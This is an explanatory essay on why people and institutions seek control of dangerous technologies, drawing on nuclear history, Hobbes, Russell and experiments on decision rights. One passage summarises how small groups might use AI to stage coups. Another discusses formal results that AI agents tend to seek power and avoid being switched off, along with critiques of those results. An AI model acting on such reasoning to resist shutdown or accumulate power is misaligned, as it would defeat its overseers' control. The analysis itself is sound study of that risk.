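# Why people and institutions seek power over dangerous technologies

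## What does it mean to want power over a technology?

People who believe that a technology could cause a catastrophe often try to control it themselves. Physicists who feared an atomic bomb in German hands helped the United States build one, and some people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) run companies that develop it. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and historians have offered several explanations, including fear, duty, ambition and competitive pressure. These explanations are hard to test against each other because they often predict the same conduct.

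Albert Einstein's letter to President Franklin D. Roosevelt in the summer before the Second World War illustrates the difficulty. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) wrote that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium now seemed almost certain "in the immediate future", and that extremely powerful bombs might follow. He advised the government to secure uranium ore, help the physicists find money for faster experiments, and keep in touch with them. He did not explicitly ask for a bomb, but the work he wanted was the first step towards one.

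Several motives could explain Einstein's letter to the president. Einstein himself named duty. Fear of an enemy would also fit, since he pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. A physicist who was curious whether the chain reaction would work had reason to ask for quicker experiments, and one who needed money had reason to mention private donors. An ambitious physicist could expect fame from a new source of energy. Someone who wanted influence had reason to ask for "permanent contact" between the physicists and the administration, through a person who had the president's confidence.

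Any of these six motives could have led to the same letter, and the outcome doesn't show which ones did. Physicist Leo Szilard, who had drafted much of the letter, attended the 21 October 1939 meeting of the government's new uranium committee, and limited support soon followed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Both a frightened man and an ambitious one would have welcomed that result. Einstein and Szilard need not have shared a motive, and either may have had several.

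### The main terms

The political theorist Lukes (2012) defines power most generally as the capacity to bring about or prevent significant effects. *Power to* is the ability to bring about what one wants, such as an engineer's ability to start a reactor. *Power over* is the ability to get other people to do or accept something, whether or not they agree. A regulator who can shut the reactor down has power over the engineer, and an owner who can run it beside a town that objects has power over the town. Lukes speaks of power over people only where the effects harm their interests. The wider definition used here leaves open whether those people gain or lose, which is useful when someone seeking control claims to be protecting them.

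Theorists disagree about how "power over" and "power to" are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) contrasts Max Weber's definition of power, the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance, with Thomas Hobbes's, a person's present means to some future good. Some writers treat "power over" as one kind of "power to", namely the capacity to impose one's will. Others, such as Hanna Pitkin, think "power" has two different meanings that no single account should merge. Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* (2023) describes a similar disagreement between a view that reduces all social power to power over others and a view that starts from the power to effect outcomes.

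Abizadeh's second view is the more natural starting point for technology, because people don't impose their will on a reactor as they might on a neighbour. Control of a machine begins as "power to" and becomes "power over" when other people want to use the machine or have to live with its effects. A physicist who wants only the ability to produce a chain reaction could therefore end up with power over millions of people.

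Power can also exist without anyone using it. In his later work, Lukes describes power as a potential that may never be realised, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A government that never fires its missiles still has power over neighbours who take into account the possibility that it will. So a person can want control of a weapon while hoping that nobody ever uses it.

People can feel powerful because they direct others (*influence*) or because they are free from others' direction (*autonomy*). *A two-factor scale of perceived power* (Kim and May, 2025) presents a questionnaire that measures the two separately, under the names social power and personal power, and reports twelve studies of it with 2,878 participants. "People take orders from me" is an item for influence, and "Others have little to no say regarding what I do" is one for autonomy. Among 275 students the two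 sets of answers were practically unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), although the relation varied from sample to sample. The questionnaire measures the power people believe they have rather than the power they want, but the distinction applies to both. A state may seek the same nuclear weapon to dictate to its neighbours or to prevent them from dictating to it.

A thing has *instrumental value* if it helps to get something else, as a train ticket does, and *intrinsic value* if it is worth having for its own sake, as many people think happiness is. Hobbes's definition treats power as instrumental. The "need for power" that some psychologists study is closer to wanting power for its own sake. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) defines it as a capacity for getting pleasure out of having impact on others. Hannah Arendt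 also treated power as an end in itself, but she meant people's ability to act together, so her view doesn't support the idea that people crave command. *Motives relate to cooperation in social dilemmas* defines the power motive as a desire to influence or control "people or processes", and "processes" could include technology. The head of a laboratory might want to control an AI system to prevent an accident, or because they enjoy being the one who decides.

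A *transformative technology* is one that could change who holds power in the world or how most people live. Steam power is one example. According to the notes for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, the Industrial Revolution created the conditions for democracies to flourish because nations needed educated citizens to use the new technologies. This claim is sweeping, but it illustrates how machines built for factories might alter politics.

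*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm to a large part of humanity or all of it. The bomb that Einstein imagined in 1939 would have arrived by boat and destroyed a port and some of the land around it, which would have been terrible but not catastrophic in this sense. A war with thousands of such bombs would be catastrophic, and so would a laboratory-made pathogen that killed people on every continent. A technology such as the printing press can be transformative without posing a catastrophic risk.

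### Control of a technology and the holding of an office

Control of a technology may need separate treatment from the power that presidents and generals have over other people. An office usually comes with limits on who can hold it and for how long, and it depends on the cooperation of people who can refuse orders. Even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, as the summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants.

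If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group may be able to seize power without them, because fewer people are left who could refuse to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that senior officials in an AI project or a government could gain exclusive access to systems with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offense, and use them to increase their power until they could stage a coup. This forecast depends on how capable the systems become and how tightly one group can control access to them.

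Control of a technology may also be hard to reverse. Engineers keep their knowledge of a design even after an election removes a minister, and a group that is ahead may use its lead to stop others from catching up. The people whom the technology affects may have had no say in who controls it. *Patenting the bomb* recounts how the US government secretly tried to acquire a monopoly on the patent rights for inventions used in nuclear weapons and nuclear energy during the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Voters could not object because they did not know about it. Such power lacks an obvious source of *legitimacy*. Power is legitimate when those subject to it have good reason to accept it, for instance because they consented or can remove its holder.

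Power over a technology differs in degree from power held through an office. Soldiers have seized offices without anyone's consent, and the Manhattan Project needed a very large workforce. In many nuclear-armed countries, control of the weapons comes with an office. The features that matter are how few people it takes to gain the power, how hard it is to undo, and who had a say, and these have to be checked case by case.

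### Individual motives and institutional behaviour

An official could have supported each step of the atomic patent policy out of caution and still have helped to build a monopoly. According to WVIA (2008), an American public broadcaster, the policy was driven by worries that scientists who owned patents might try to control how others used their inventions, and that an inventor abroad might patent something first and cause trouble later. Both worries were defensive, but by the end of the war the government owned patents on "practically everything related to atomic energy research", the historian Alex Wellerstein told WVIA.

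Institutions can seek power in this way even if no member craves it. A department head who wants to do her job well asks for a little more money and authority than she had last year, her colleagues do the same, and the organisation grows although nobody set out to enlarge it. Two rival laboratories may both prefer to move slowly, but if each believes the other will not wait, both will hurry to get control first. Selection also favours power-seeking, whether or not anyone intends it, because organisations that gather resources tend to outlast those that do not, and they tend to promote people who are good at gathering them. After some years, the survivors look as though somebody designed them to expand. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term *structural power-seeking* for a tendency to act in ways that significantly increase one's power, whatever the motive.

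These arguments are about incentives, and finding out whether they hold for a particular ministry or company requires examining its accounts, minutes and rules. A laboratory whose members are all modest and well-meaning may still accumulate control that nobody can check, and a company's steady growth in power is poor evidence that its founder wanted to dominate anyone. "The government wanted the patents" is shorthand for what many people did under certain rules, and studying one person's psychology would not explain it.

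### What evidence could tell motives apart

When several motives lead to the same act, the evidence that helps distinguish them comes from situations where they would lead to different acts. Four kinds of evidence are worth looking for.

One clue to people's motives is what they do when their stated reason for wanting control disappears. The danger of a German bomb ended with Germany's defeat in 1945. The summary of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014), a conversation with Szilard's biographer, mentions Szilard's efforts to curb the use of nuclear weapons after Germany surrendered. Those efforts fit a fear of Germany better than a wish to see his invention triumph. He may still have wanted influence, since petitioning a president is an attempt to influence him. People can also find a new reason to keep the same control. Doing this repeatedly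 should raise suspicion, although the new danger is sometimes real.

What people give up to keep control of a technology is also evidence of how much it matters to them, and better evidence than what they say. UC San Diego's archive exhibition *Szilard and the Manhattan Project* records that Szilard fell out with the government over his patents, and that his employment stopped until the two sides had settled the matter. He evidently cared a good deal about something, but a patent gives its owner both money and a say over how the invention is used, and Szilard did ask for financial compensation. A sacrifice like his shows how strongly a person wants something, but may not show which part of it he wants. A better test would be to offer him either the money or the say without the other.

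People writing private letters and diaries have no public to impress, but they may still be wrong about their own motives. Kant argued in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals* that even after the sharpest self-examination, a person who finds only duty among his reasons cannot be certain that no secret impulse of self-love was at work. Modern measurements give this doubt some support. Köllner and Schultheiss combined studies that had measured people's motives both through questionnaires and through stories the participants wrote about pictures, which trained coders scored for signs of each motive. For the power motive, the correlation between the two measures was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. On that estimate, the two measures share well under one percent of their variance.

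This figure may mean that people lack insight into their wish for power, or that they conceal it on questionnaires because it sounds unpleasant, a possibility Köllner and Schultheiss took seriously. It may also mean simply that the stories and the questionnaires measure different things. Under any of these explanations, a person's sincere private denial that they care for power is weak evidence, as is a boast that they do.

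The last kind of evidence is whether people accept limits. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with multiple stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Someone who wants command gives up much more by agreeing to such terms than someone who mainly wants the technology to be safe. The test works only if accepting the limit means a real sacrifice and somebody else can enforce it. Refusal doesn't prove that a person wants command, because they may honestly think that the auditor is incompetent or that a less careful rival will ignore the rules. Public generosity doesn't prove much either, because people with a strong power motive care particularly about reputation and prestige. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in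 the dictator game* describes an experiment in which one player decided how to divide money with another, and the effect of arousing the power motive depended on social presence.

Most of this evidence is missing for living people. Their private papers are closed, the danger they cite is usually still there, and nobody has yet asked them to give up anything they could not easily spare. Observers also make mistakes when they judge motives. *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* found that once people learned that one cause had definitely influenced an event, they thought it less likely that another possible cause had influenced it too. The proposed explanation is that people look for just enough causes to explain the event and ignore or dismiss the rest. The habit weakened when participants were more motivated and had to confront their own discounting, so it can be corrected. A reader who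 learns that the founder of an AI company stands to become rich may therefore conclude that the founder's fear of AI is a pretence, though both motives could be real. It is safer to describe what the founder did, such as keeping a controlling vote or turning down an outside audit, if the records confirm it.

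## Do people want power as a means or for its own sake?

People who want power only as a means should stop wanting more once they are sure of getting what they wanted it for, while people who want it for its own sake have no such stopping point. This matters for dangerous technologies because a reliable guarantee of safety might persuade a frightened government to give up a weapon, but would do little to persuade one that enjoyed having it.

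In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known argument that people seek power as a means to other ends, and AI researchers have since expressed part of it mathematically. Writers in an older tradition, going back at least to Augustine, have held that some people want to rule whether or not it gets them anything.

### Hobbes's argument

In the chapter *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, Hobbes counted almost any means to a future good as power, including strength, money, friends and luck. He included even a reputation for power, since it attracts people who need protection. Power tends to grow because it helps people get more of it, and Hobbes compared it to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes.

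Hobbes ranked science low among the sources of power. He argued that few people can recognise scientific knowledge, so few defer to those who have it, and that craftsmen get the credit for fortifications and engines of war even though the work depends on mathematics. By this reasoning, a physicist with an idea for a bomb has little power until a government believes him, which fits Szilard's wish to reach the president through someone as famous as Einstein.

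Hobbes argues in *Of the Difference of Manners* that people want to be sure they can keep enjoying good things in future, and that this leads to "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He does not think greed is always the cause. Someone may be content with moderate power and still have to seek more, because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have.

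In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes argued that conflict follows because people are roughly equal. The weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, so nobody is strong enough to be safe, and everybody has some hope of getting what they want. Two people who want the same thing fight for gain. People who distrust each other fight out of what Hobbes called "diffidence". He thought the most reasonable way for them to be safe was "anticipation", or mastering others by force or trickery until nobody is left who could endanger them. People also fight for glory, over a smile or a word they take as contempt.

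Hobbes thought that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake and carry it further than their security requires. Even a few of them force neighbours who would have been content to stay within modest bounds to expand as well or be overrun. A modest person and a conqueror will therefore act much alike where no authority protects them from each other. Hobbes's example is kings, who have no common superior and keep forts, guns and spies on their frontiers however peaceful their temperament.

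### Two groups that want only safety

A small game makes the argument from diffidence easier to check. Two groups, A and B, must each decide whether to build a weapon without seeing what the other is doing. The numbers are invented and measure how good each result is for A (first) and B (second).

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

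Neither group wants to conquer anyone. Weapons are expensive and dangerous to keep, so both groups like it best when nobody has them. The worst result is to be unarmed next to an armed neighbour. A would hold back if it knew that B would too, because a payoff of 4 is better than 3, but it would arm if it knew that B would arm, because 2 is better than 0.

However, A doesn't know whether B will arm. Suppose A thinks B will arm with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − p) to A on average, and arming is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Arming is better whenever p is greater than 1/3, so A may arm even though it thinks B will probably hold back. If B reasons the same way, both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

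Hobbes's conquerors make this result more likely even if they are uncommon. Suppose A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that B is a conqueror who will arm regardless. That alone is not enough to make A arm. But a peaceful B also worries about A and might arm out of fear. If A thinks the chance that a peaceful B will arm is more than one in six, the total chance that B will arm exceeds one third (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 1/3), and A arms. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which what each side does to be safe makes the other less safe. Rivalry between nuclear-armed states is the usual example.

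The threshold depends on how bad it is to be caught unarmed. If being caught unarmed is worth −6 instead of 0, because the unarmed group could be destroyed, arming is the better choice whenever p is above 1/9. So people who believe a technology will be decisive have reason to get it first on a fairly slight suspicion, even if they take no pleasure in power.

A different change to the payoffs makes the motive gain instead of diffidence. If a group gets 5 from being the only one armed, it will arm whatever it expects the other to do. An outside observer sees the same weapons in both cases, but if inspectors could prove that B had no weapon, a frightened group would lose its reason to arm and a greedy group would not. Real groups also talk, watch each other and choose more than once, all of which can help. Hobbes's remedy was a common authority strong enough to punish attackers, which would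 change the payoffs.

### Power as the value of one's options

Hobbes started from the idea that power helps with almost any aim. Whether that is true depends on what counts as power and which aims people have. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power precisely enough to prove results about it. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in ways that earn rewards, but the definition works for anything that moves between situations and has goals.

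In their model the world consists of *states*, and an agent's actions take it from one state to another. A *reward function* R gives each state a number and so represents a goal. The power of a state s is how well an agent starting there could do on average, over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the largest total reward that an agent with goal R can collect starting from s. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step from now counts nine tenths as much as the same reward now. E is the average over goals R, drawn from whatever probability distribution one chooses. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent has no control over that state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches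 1.

In a simple example, a person in a hallway must choose one of several rooms and stay there for good. Each room has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and independent of the others. A room with value x gives a reward of x at every later step. After discounting, these rewards add up to x × γ/(1 − γ), which the factor in front of the formula turns back into x. The power of standing in the hallway is therefore the average value of the best room.

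With one door, that average is 0.5. With n doors, the best room is worth less than x only if all n rooms are, which has probability xⁿ, so the best room is worth n/(n + 1) on average. Two doors give about 0.67, three give 0.75 and ten give about 0.91. We can therefore say that having three doors is better than having one before we know anything about what the person likes.

Suppose the hallway has one room on the left and three on the right. If each room is equally likely to be the best, three goals in four favour going right. If the room on the left stands for death, prison or being switched off, most goals favour staying out of it. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result for environments with certain symmetries. For any goal, across the ways of shuffling which states get which rewards, the wider set of options is best at least as often as the narrower one. They illustrate this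 with the video game Pac-Man. If the rules stay the same but the scoring is arbitrary, it is still usually best not to be eaten by a ghost.

These theorems cover perfect players in finite worlds that they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold more widely. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and said they did not yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

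### From useful options to seeking power

More options may be useful but still not worth getting. A fourth door in the hallway raises the average value of the best room from 0.75 to 0.80, so anyone who would have to give up more than 0.05 to open it should leave it shut. An eleventh door adds less than 0.01. Someone who already knows which room they want gains nothing from the others. Extra doors also add little for a person with modest goals. If they are content with any room worth at least 0.3, three doors will give them one about 97 percent of the time, and more doors can raise that chance by no more than three percentage points.

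People also react when others seek power. If a laboratory director collects vetoes over her colleagues' work, they may stop telling her things, and a country that arms in public gives its neighbours reason to fear it. The formula can allow for this, because a complete description of each state of the world would include everyone's reactions. But then weapons, money and titles do not always increase a person's power, so "people seek power" no longer means that people will try to get them.

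Even a real increase in power can be a mistake. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of goals. Suppose one road goes straight to two towns, and a second road takes longer to reach them but also leads to a third. The second road keeps more destinations open, but if equal numbers of travellers want each town, two in three should take the first because it gets them there sooner.

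Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents actually pursue it, and that they pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He gives the example that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad is writing about fears of AI, but his example is about a person and applies at least as well to scientists and officials.

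Thorstad also objects to arguments that count goals. Suppose we replace the single room on the left of the hallway with a thousand similar cells. If we treat each cell as a separate option, most goals now favour going left, and we should expect people to choose the cells. Thorstad calls his own version of this case Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see that the cells are alike, we admit that the answer depends on how we divide the world into options. In another of his examples, a man can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more imaginable sets of values that would lead him to do something terrible, but it does not make him any more likely to be a criminal. Thorstad raised five challenges to such theorems in an earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

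Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some goals are more likely than others and that designers usually try to choose good ones. Their theorems describe what to expect of an agent when we know nothing about its goals, but we always know something about people's goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the original idea. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. If position X allows everything that position Y allows and something more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose X than Y. If X extends the possibilities in every direction, as money or energy roughly does, almost every agent will strictly prefer it and will run at least a small risk to get it. J. Dmitri Gallow had objected that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney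 replies that his results also bear on how much agents will give up for power, and that they cover survival and information gathering as special cases. He concedes that real choices seldom fit the pattern, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. A veto lets its holder rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost lets its holder triple the odds of any single outcome, giving it a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12. A person who dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should want the veto, because it rules that outcome out, whereas the boost leaves a 1/12 chance of it. A person who longs for one outcome and cares nothing for the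 others should want the boost, which gives them a 1/4 chance of getting it, compared with 1/9 under the veto.

Fear of a catastrophe from a dangerous technology is mainly a reason to want a veto over it. That fear alone doesn't explain why some people who cite it ask to direct how everyone uses the technology. They may still have a good reason, for instance that nobody can offer them a veto because rivals would build the technology anyway.

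An agent with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, has every veto and every boost, so it doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of power. Tarsney therefore thinks that the usefulness of power predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, unless they would have to give up a lot to seek it or their lives would already be very good without it. It predicts much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful cannot hope for that much and may have to give up a quiet private life to try. On this view, what people believe about a technology matters as much as their character. An official who thinks that AGI will make its owner unbeatable has a stronger instrumental reason to want control of it than one who expects it to spread as electricity did.

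Thorstad has the stronger position about humans, because most people plainly care about things that would keep them from taking all the power they could. The mathematics supports Hobbes's definition of power as a general-purpose means, but gives little support to his conclusion that a reasonable person will try to master everyone else. That conclusion depends on fear and on the lack of anyone to enforce the peace.

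### Power as an end

Hobbes expected rulers who had made themselves secure at home and abroad to develop a new desire. Some would want fame from new conquest, others ease and pleasure, and others admiration for their skill in some art. So on his account, many secure rulers should lose interest in further conquest. Thinkers who treat power as an end expected this less often.

In *The City of God*, written after the Goths sacked Rome in 410, Augustine called the "lust for domination" (*libido dominandi*) the mark of the earthly city. He traced it to pride. In his view, God made people equals under him, but a proud person cannot bear equality and tries to take God's place over the others. His desire also controls him. Augustine distinguished this lust from the love of glory. Someone who wants praise from good judges has some reason to behave well, but someone who wants only to dominate, as Augustine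 thought Nero did, does not need anyone's approval. A person driven by this lust would therefore value control even if nobody else ever learned about it, while a seeker of glory would have no use for secret control.

Augustine expected safety to make ambition worse. He recalled that the Roman statesman Scipio Nasica had argued against destroying Carthage because he thought the Romans needed an enemy to fear. Rome destroyed the city in 146 BC, and Augustine blamed the later civil strife on ambition that fear no longer restrained. A man who sought power out of fear, as Hobbes described, would have sought less of it once Carthage fell. The example is weak evidence, though, because Augustine took it from Roman moralists who had a lesson to teach. A follower of Hobbes could also answer that the leading Romans were still not secure, since they now had each other to fear.

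In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche wrote that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only one of the common results. If he was right, people will sometimes give up safety for power, which makes little sense if they wanted power in order to be safe. They may also seek out opponents and obstacles that a cautious person would avoid.

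Scholars dispute what Nietzsche meant by the "will to power". The book with that title is a selection from his notebooks that his sister and a friend compiled after his mental collapse. Martin Heidegger, who relied heavily on the notebooks, read the will to power as a theory of what everything fundamentally is. Walter Kaufmann read it as a psychological drive whose highest form is mastery of oneself, and Bernard Reginster as a desire to overcome resistance. Anyone who favors a gentle reading has to account for passages in *Beyond Good and Evil* that describe life as essentially the overpowering of what is weaker.

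The readings lead to different predictions about technology. An engineer who wants to overcome resistance will lose interest in a reactor once it runs smoothly, and may happily hand it over. An engineer who wants to dominate will stay, because running the reactor gives her power over the town. The resistance reading describes a kind of "power to", and people with that motive could be much easier to live with.

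Bertrand Russell's *Power* (1938) gives the fullest account of the love of power as a basic human motive. Russell thought this love takes over once people have met their basic needs. Animals rest when they have eaten, but human beings can imagine having more, and Russell called imagination "the goad that forces human beings into restless exertion". Hobbes's argument from diffidence implies that people seek power hardest when they feel threatened, whereas Russell's implies that the rich and safe also want it, perhaps even more strongly, because hunger no longer distracts them.

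Russell argued that the impulse to power is explicit in leaders and implicit in followers, so the theory can hold even though most people never try to lead anyone. People who doubt their own ability to command follow a leader who seems to have the courage and judgement for it, and they feel his triumphs as their own. Russell wrote that in timid people, love of power is disguised as an impulse to submit. A citizen who will never come near a missile may therefore be proud that her country has one, for reasons other than her own safety.

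Russell's theory is hard to refute because it counts both giving orders and obeying them as love of power. But Russell also explained obedience by fear. An unruly child will do what a competent adult says if the house is on fire, and the Pankhursts, who had led a militant campaign for women's votes, made their peace with the politician David Lloyd George when the First World War came. Hobbes had also observed that fear of death disposes people to obey a common power. So danger can make people hand over control as well as seize it. The two explanations of obedience can predict different behavior. Followers who want a share in triumph should leave a leader who stops winning, while frightened followers should stay as long as they are in danger and believe that he can protect them.

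Russell thought that people are also drawn to work that uses their skills. A man who has learnt to drop bombs from an aeroplane will prefer that to humdrum peacetime jobs, and one who has learnt to fight yellow fever will prefer that to army surgery. Neither needs to want power over others. Russell added that a pacifist scientist cannot ensure that others will not use his discoveries to make the next war more destructive. This gives even a scientist with no love of power a reason to want some say over how others use his work.

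History rarely shows whether Hobbes or these writers are right, because nobody is ever completely secure. A ruler who keeps seeking power can always point to some remaining danger, and Hobbes also expected the desire for power to be restless and to end "only in death." Nobody can make a head of state completely safe without power and see whether he still wants it. But experimenters can run a small version of the test proposed for Szilard by asking people how much money they would give up to keep a decision in their own hands.

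## What has research measured about the wish for control?

People who keep control of a decision usually get other benefits too, such as a result they prefer or protection from someone else's poor judgement. To learn whether people also value making the decision itself, an experimenter has to work out how much those other benefits are worth to them and subtract that amount. Economists have done this with small sums of money. Psychologists have used questionnaires and have looked for signs of a wish for power in the stories people write and the speeches leaders give.

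### The price of keeping a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired participants in Zurich as "principals" and "agents". Each pair had a project that could succeed or fail. Whoever held the right to decide chose between two versions of the project. In most of the games, one favoured the principal and the other the agent. The decision-maker also chose how much effort to put in, up to 100, and paid for that effort. An effort of 60 gave a 60 percent chance of success.

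The principal held the decision at first but could pass it to the agent. The experimenters asked her to name the lowest effort from the agent at which she would let him decide. If they had only asked whether she wanted to pass it on, a refusal might only have meant that she expected him to be lazy. The agent had already chosen his effort, which she could not see. If it met her minimum, he got the decision; otherwise she kept it. It was in her interest to name the effort at which she was indifferent between keeping the decision and passing it on. A higher minimum could leave her with a decision she would rather have handed over, and a lower one could make her give up a decision she would rather have kept.

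Her answers define two lotteries. She faces the first if she keeps the decision and puts in the effort she planned, and the second if the agent decides and puts in exactly the minimum effort she required. If she cares only about the payments, the two should be worth the same to her. If she also likes to decide, she will have required extra effort from the agent to make up for giving up the decision, so the second lottery will be worth more.

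Later in the session, each principal valued both gambles, without being told where they came from, by stating the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each. A computer then drew a payment at random. If it was at least as large as the amount she had stated, she received it, and otherwise she played the gamble. This rule meant she could not gain by exaggerating. The difference between her two valuations is the intrinsic value of the decision. Because the same person values both gambles, the method accounts for her attitude to risk and her concern for the other player.

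One of the ten games illustrates this. The principal gets 220 points if her version of the project succeeds, 190 if the agent's does, and 100 if the project fails. A principal who wants only to earn as many points as possible on average does best with an effort of 60. That costs her 36 points and gives her a 60 percent chance of 184 points and a 40 percent chance of 64, or 136 on average. If the agent decides, she pays nothing for effort, and an effort of 40 from him is also worth 136 to her. She should therefore hand the decision to any agent who will put in at least 40. If another principal with the same attitude to points and risk insists on 60, she is demanding a gamble worth 154 points on average. She therefore requires an extra 18 points, or 1.08 Swiss francs at the experiment's exchange rate, to give up the decision.

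On average, the 69 real principals, most of them students, valued the gambles from delegation 16.7 percent more than the gambles from keeping control. About 83 percent of them put a positive value on making the decision themselves, and 16 percent put a negative value on it. The average value was positive in all ten games. Doubling the payoffs roughly doubled this value, so the principals were not just paying a small fixed amount for the fun of choosing.

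Bartling and colleagues also varied how far the interests of the two players clashed. People valued making the decision least when the clash was greatest, the opposite of what we would expect if they enjoyed getting their way against somebody else. The experimenters suggest that people feel more comfortable deciding when their choice is also good for the other person. If this holds outside the laboratory, an official who believes that everyone will benefit from his being in charge may enjoy control more than one who knows that others will suffer from it.

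Every principal started with the right to decide, so the experiment measured reluctance to give up control more directly than eagerness to get it. People often demand more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it, but the principals who were most averse to losses in a separate test did not value the decision more, which counts against ownership as the main explanation for their reluctance. The experiment also could not separate how much principals liked deciding from how much they disliked being subject to the agent.

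### Self-reliance, independence and power over others

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to separate these motives with 274 principals in France and Japan. They kept the games but varied who or what the principals faced. Some principals faced a human agent, as in Zurich, and others faced a computer program with no other person involved. For the rest, a program made the agent's decisions for a person who had no say but whose earnings depended on the result.

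A principal who faces only a program cannot have power over anyone or be under anyone's power. If she still values the decision, she must want to carry out her own choice, which Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance. With a passive person behind the program, she can have power over someone, so any increase in the value she places on the decision measures her desire for power. If that person decides instead of the program, the principal could be subject to another's will, and any further increase measures her desire for independence. The results below are in points.

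| Motive | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power over others | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Only self-reliance differed clearly from zero. In France it was worth about 91 euro cents. The negative Japanese figures, which are only weakly significant, suggest that some participants disliked having power or independence.

These results do not rule out a taste for power over others. Each condition had between 41 and 58 principals per country, and each estimate for power is the difference between two uncertain averages, so the experiment could have missed a moderate taste for power. The power on offer was also limited. A principal could affect a stranger's earnings through a project that might fail, but she gained no status or recognition, and Ferreira and colleagues note that people may value power for those benefits. In a differently designed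 experiment that they discuss, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2017) also found no taste for power but did find one for independence.

The result for self-reliance is more reliable. It suggests that an engineer may insist on running a reactor because she wants to carry out her own plan, without wanting to command the people who live near it.

In *Preferences for Power* (2020), Pikulina and Tergiman designed a game in which deciding for someone else brought no material benefit, yet a substantial fraction of participants accepted lower payoffs to do it. Participants valued power more when they determined the other person's outcome directly, and how much they valued it also depended on how much discretion they had. This may explain why the findings differ from those in France and Japan, where the principals had little discretion and the results of their choices depended partly on chance.

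Gomez-Martinez and Herz, in *Who Wants Power?*, used a method close to the one from Zurich. Participants divided money between two strangers and could not affect their own earnings. The experimenters first found two divisions that a participant considered equally good, then measured what she would pay to choose between them herself instead of leaving the choice to somebody else. Since she didn't mind which division the strangers got, her only reason to pay was to be the one who chose. They found that people in general population samples from six countries had this preference for making the choice themselves, but to very different degrees.

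These results can be consistent if the average person cares little about having power over strangers but some people care about it a lot. The differences between people may matter more than the average for predicting who will try to control a dangerous technology.

### Paying for a choice that makes no difference

People may also want control because they overestimate what it will do for them. The *illusion of control* is the belief that one's choice improves an outcome it does not affect. In *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, Sloof and von Siemens (2014) tested whether people with this belief pay more for control. Their 138 participants spent five minutes adding three-digit numbers and five minutes counting letters in jumbled strings, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. Of the participants, 95 percent preferred the sums, which were easier and earned them more.

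The participants then had to do one of the tasks again. A screen showed two boxes, A and B, with one task behind each, and nobody knew which was which. Each participant picked a box and could offer up to 50 cents to have that choice count instead of another participant's. The chance of getting the sums was one half either way. The experimenters explained this and did not start until everyone had correctly answered questions about it.

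Participants offered an average of about 19 cents to choose a task themselves rather than have another participant choose for them. Some 41 percent offered nothing, and 19 percent offered the maximum. About a quarter believed they were more likely than the other participant to find the task they preferred, and they offered 26 cents on average, compared with 16 for everyone else. But even those who knew the odds were equal offered 15 cents, so this mistaken belief seems to add to a liking for control that people already have.

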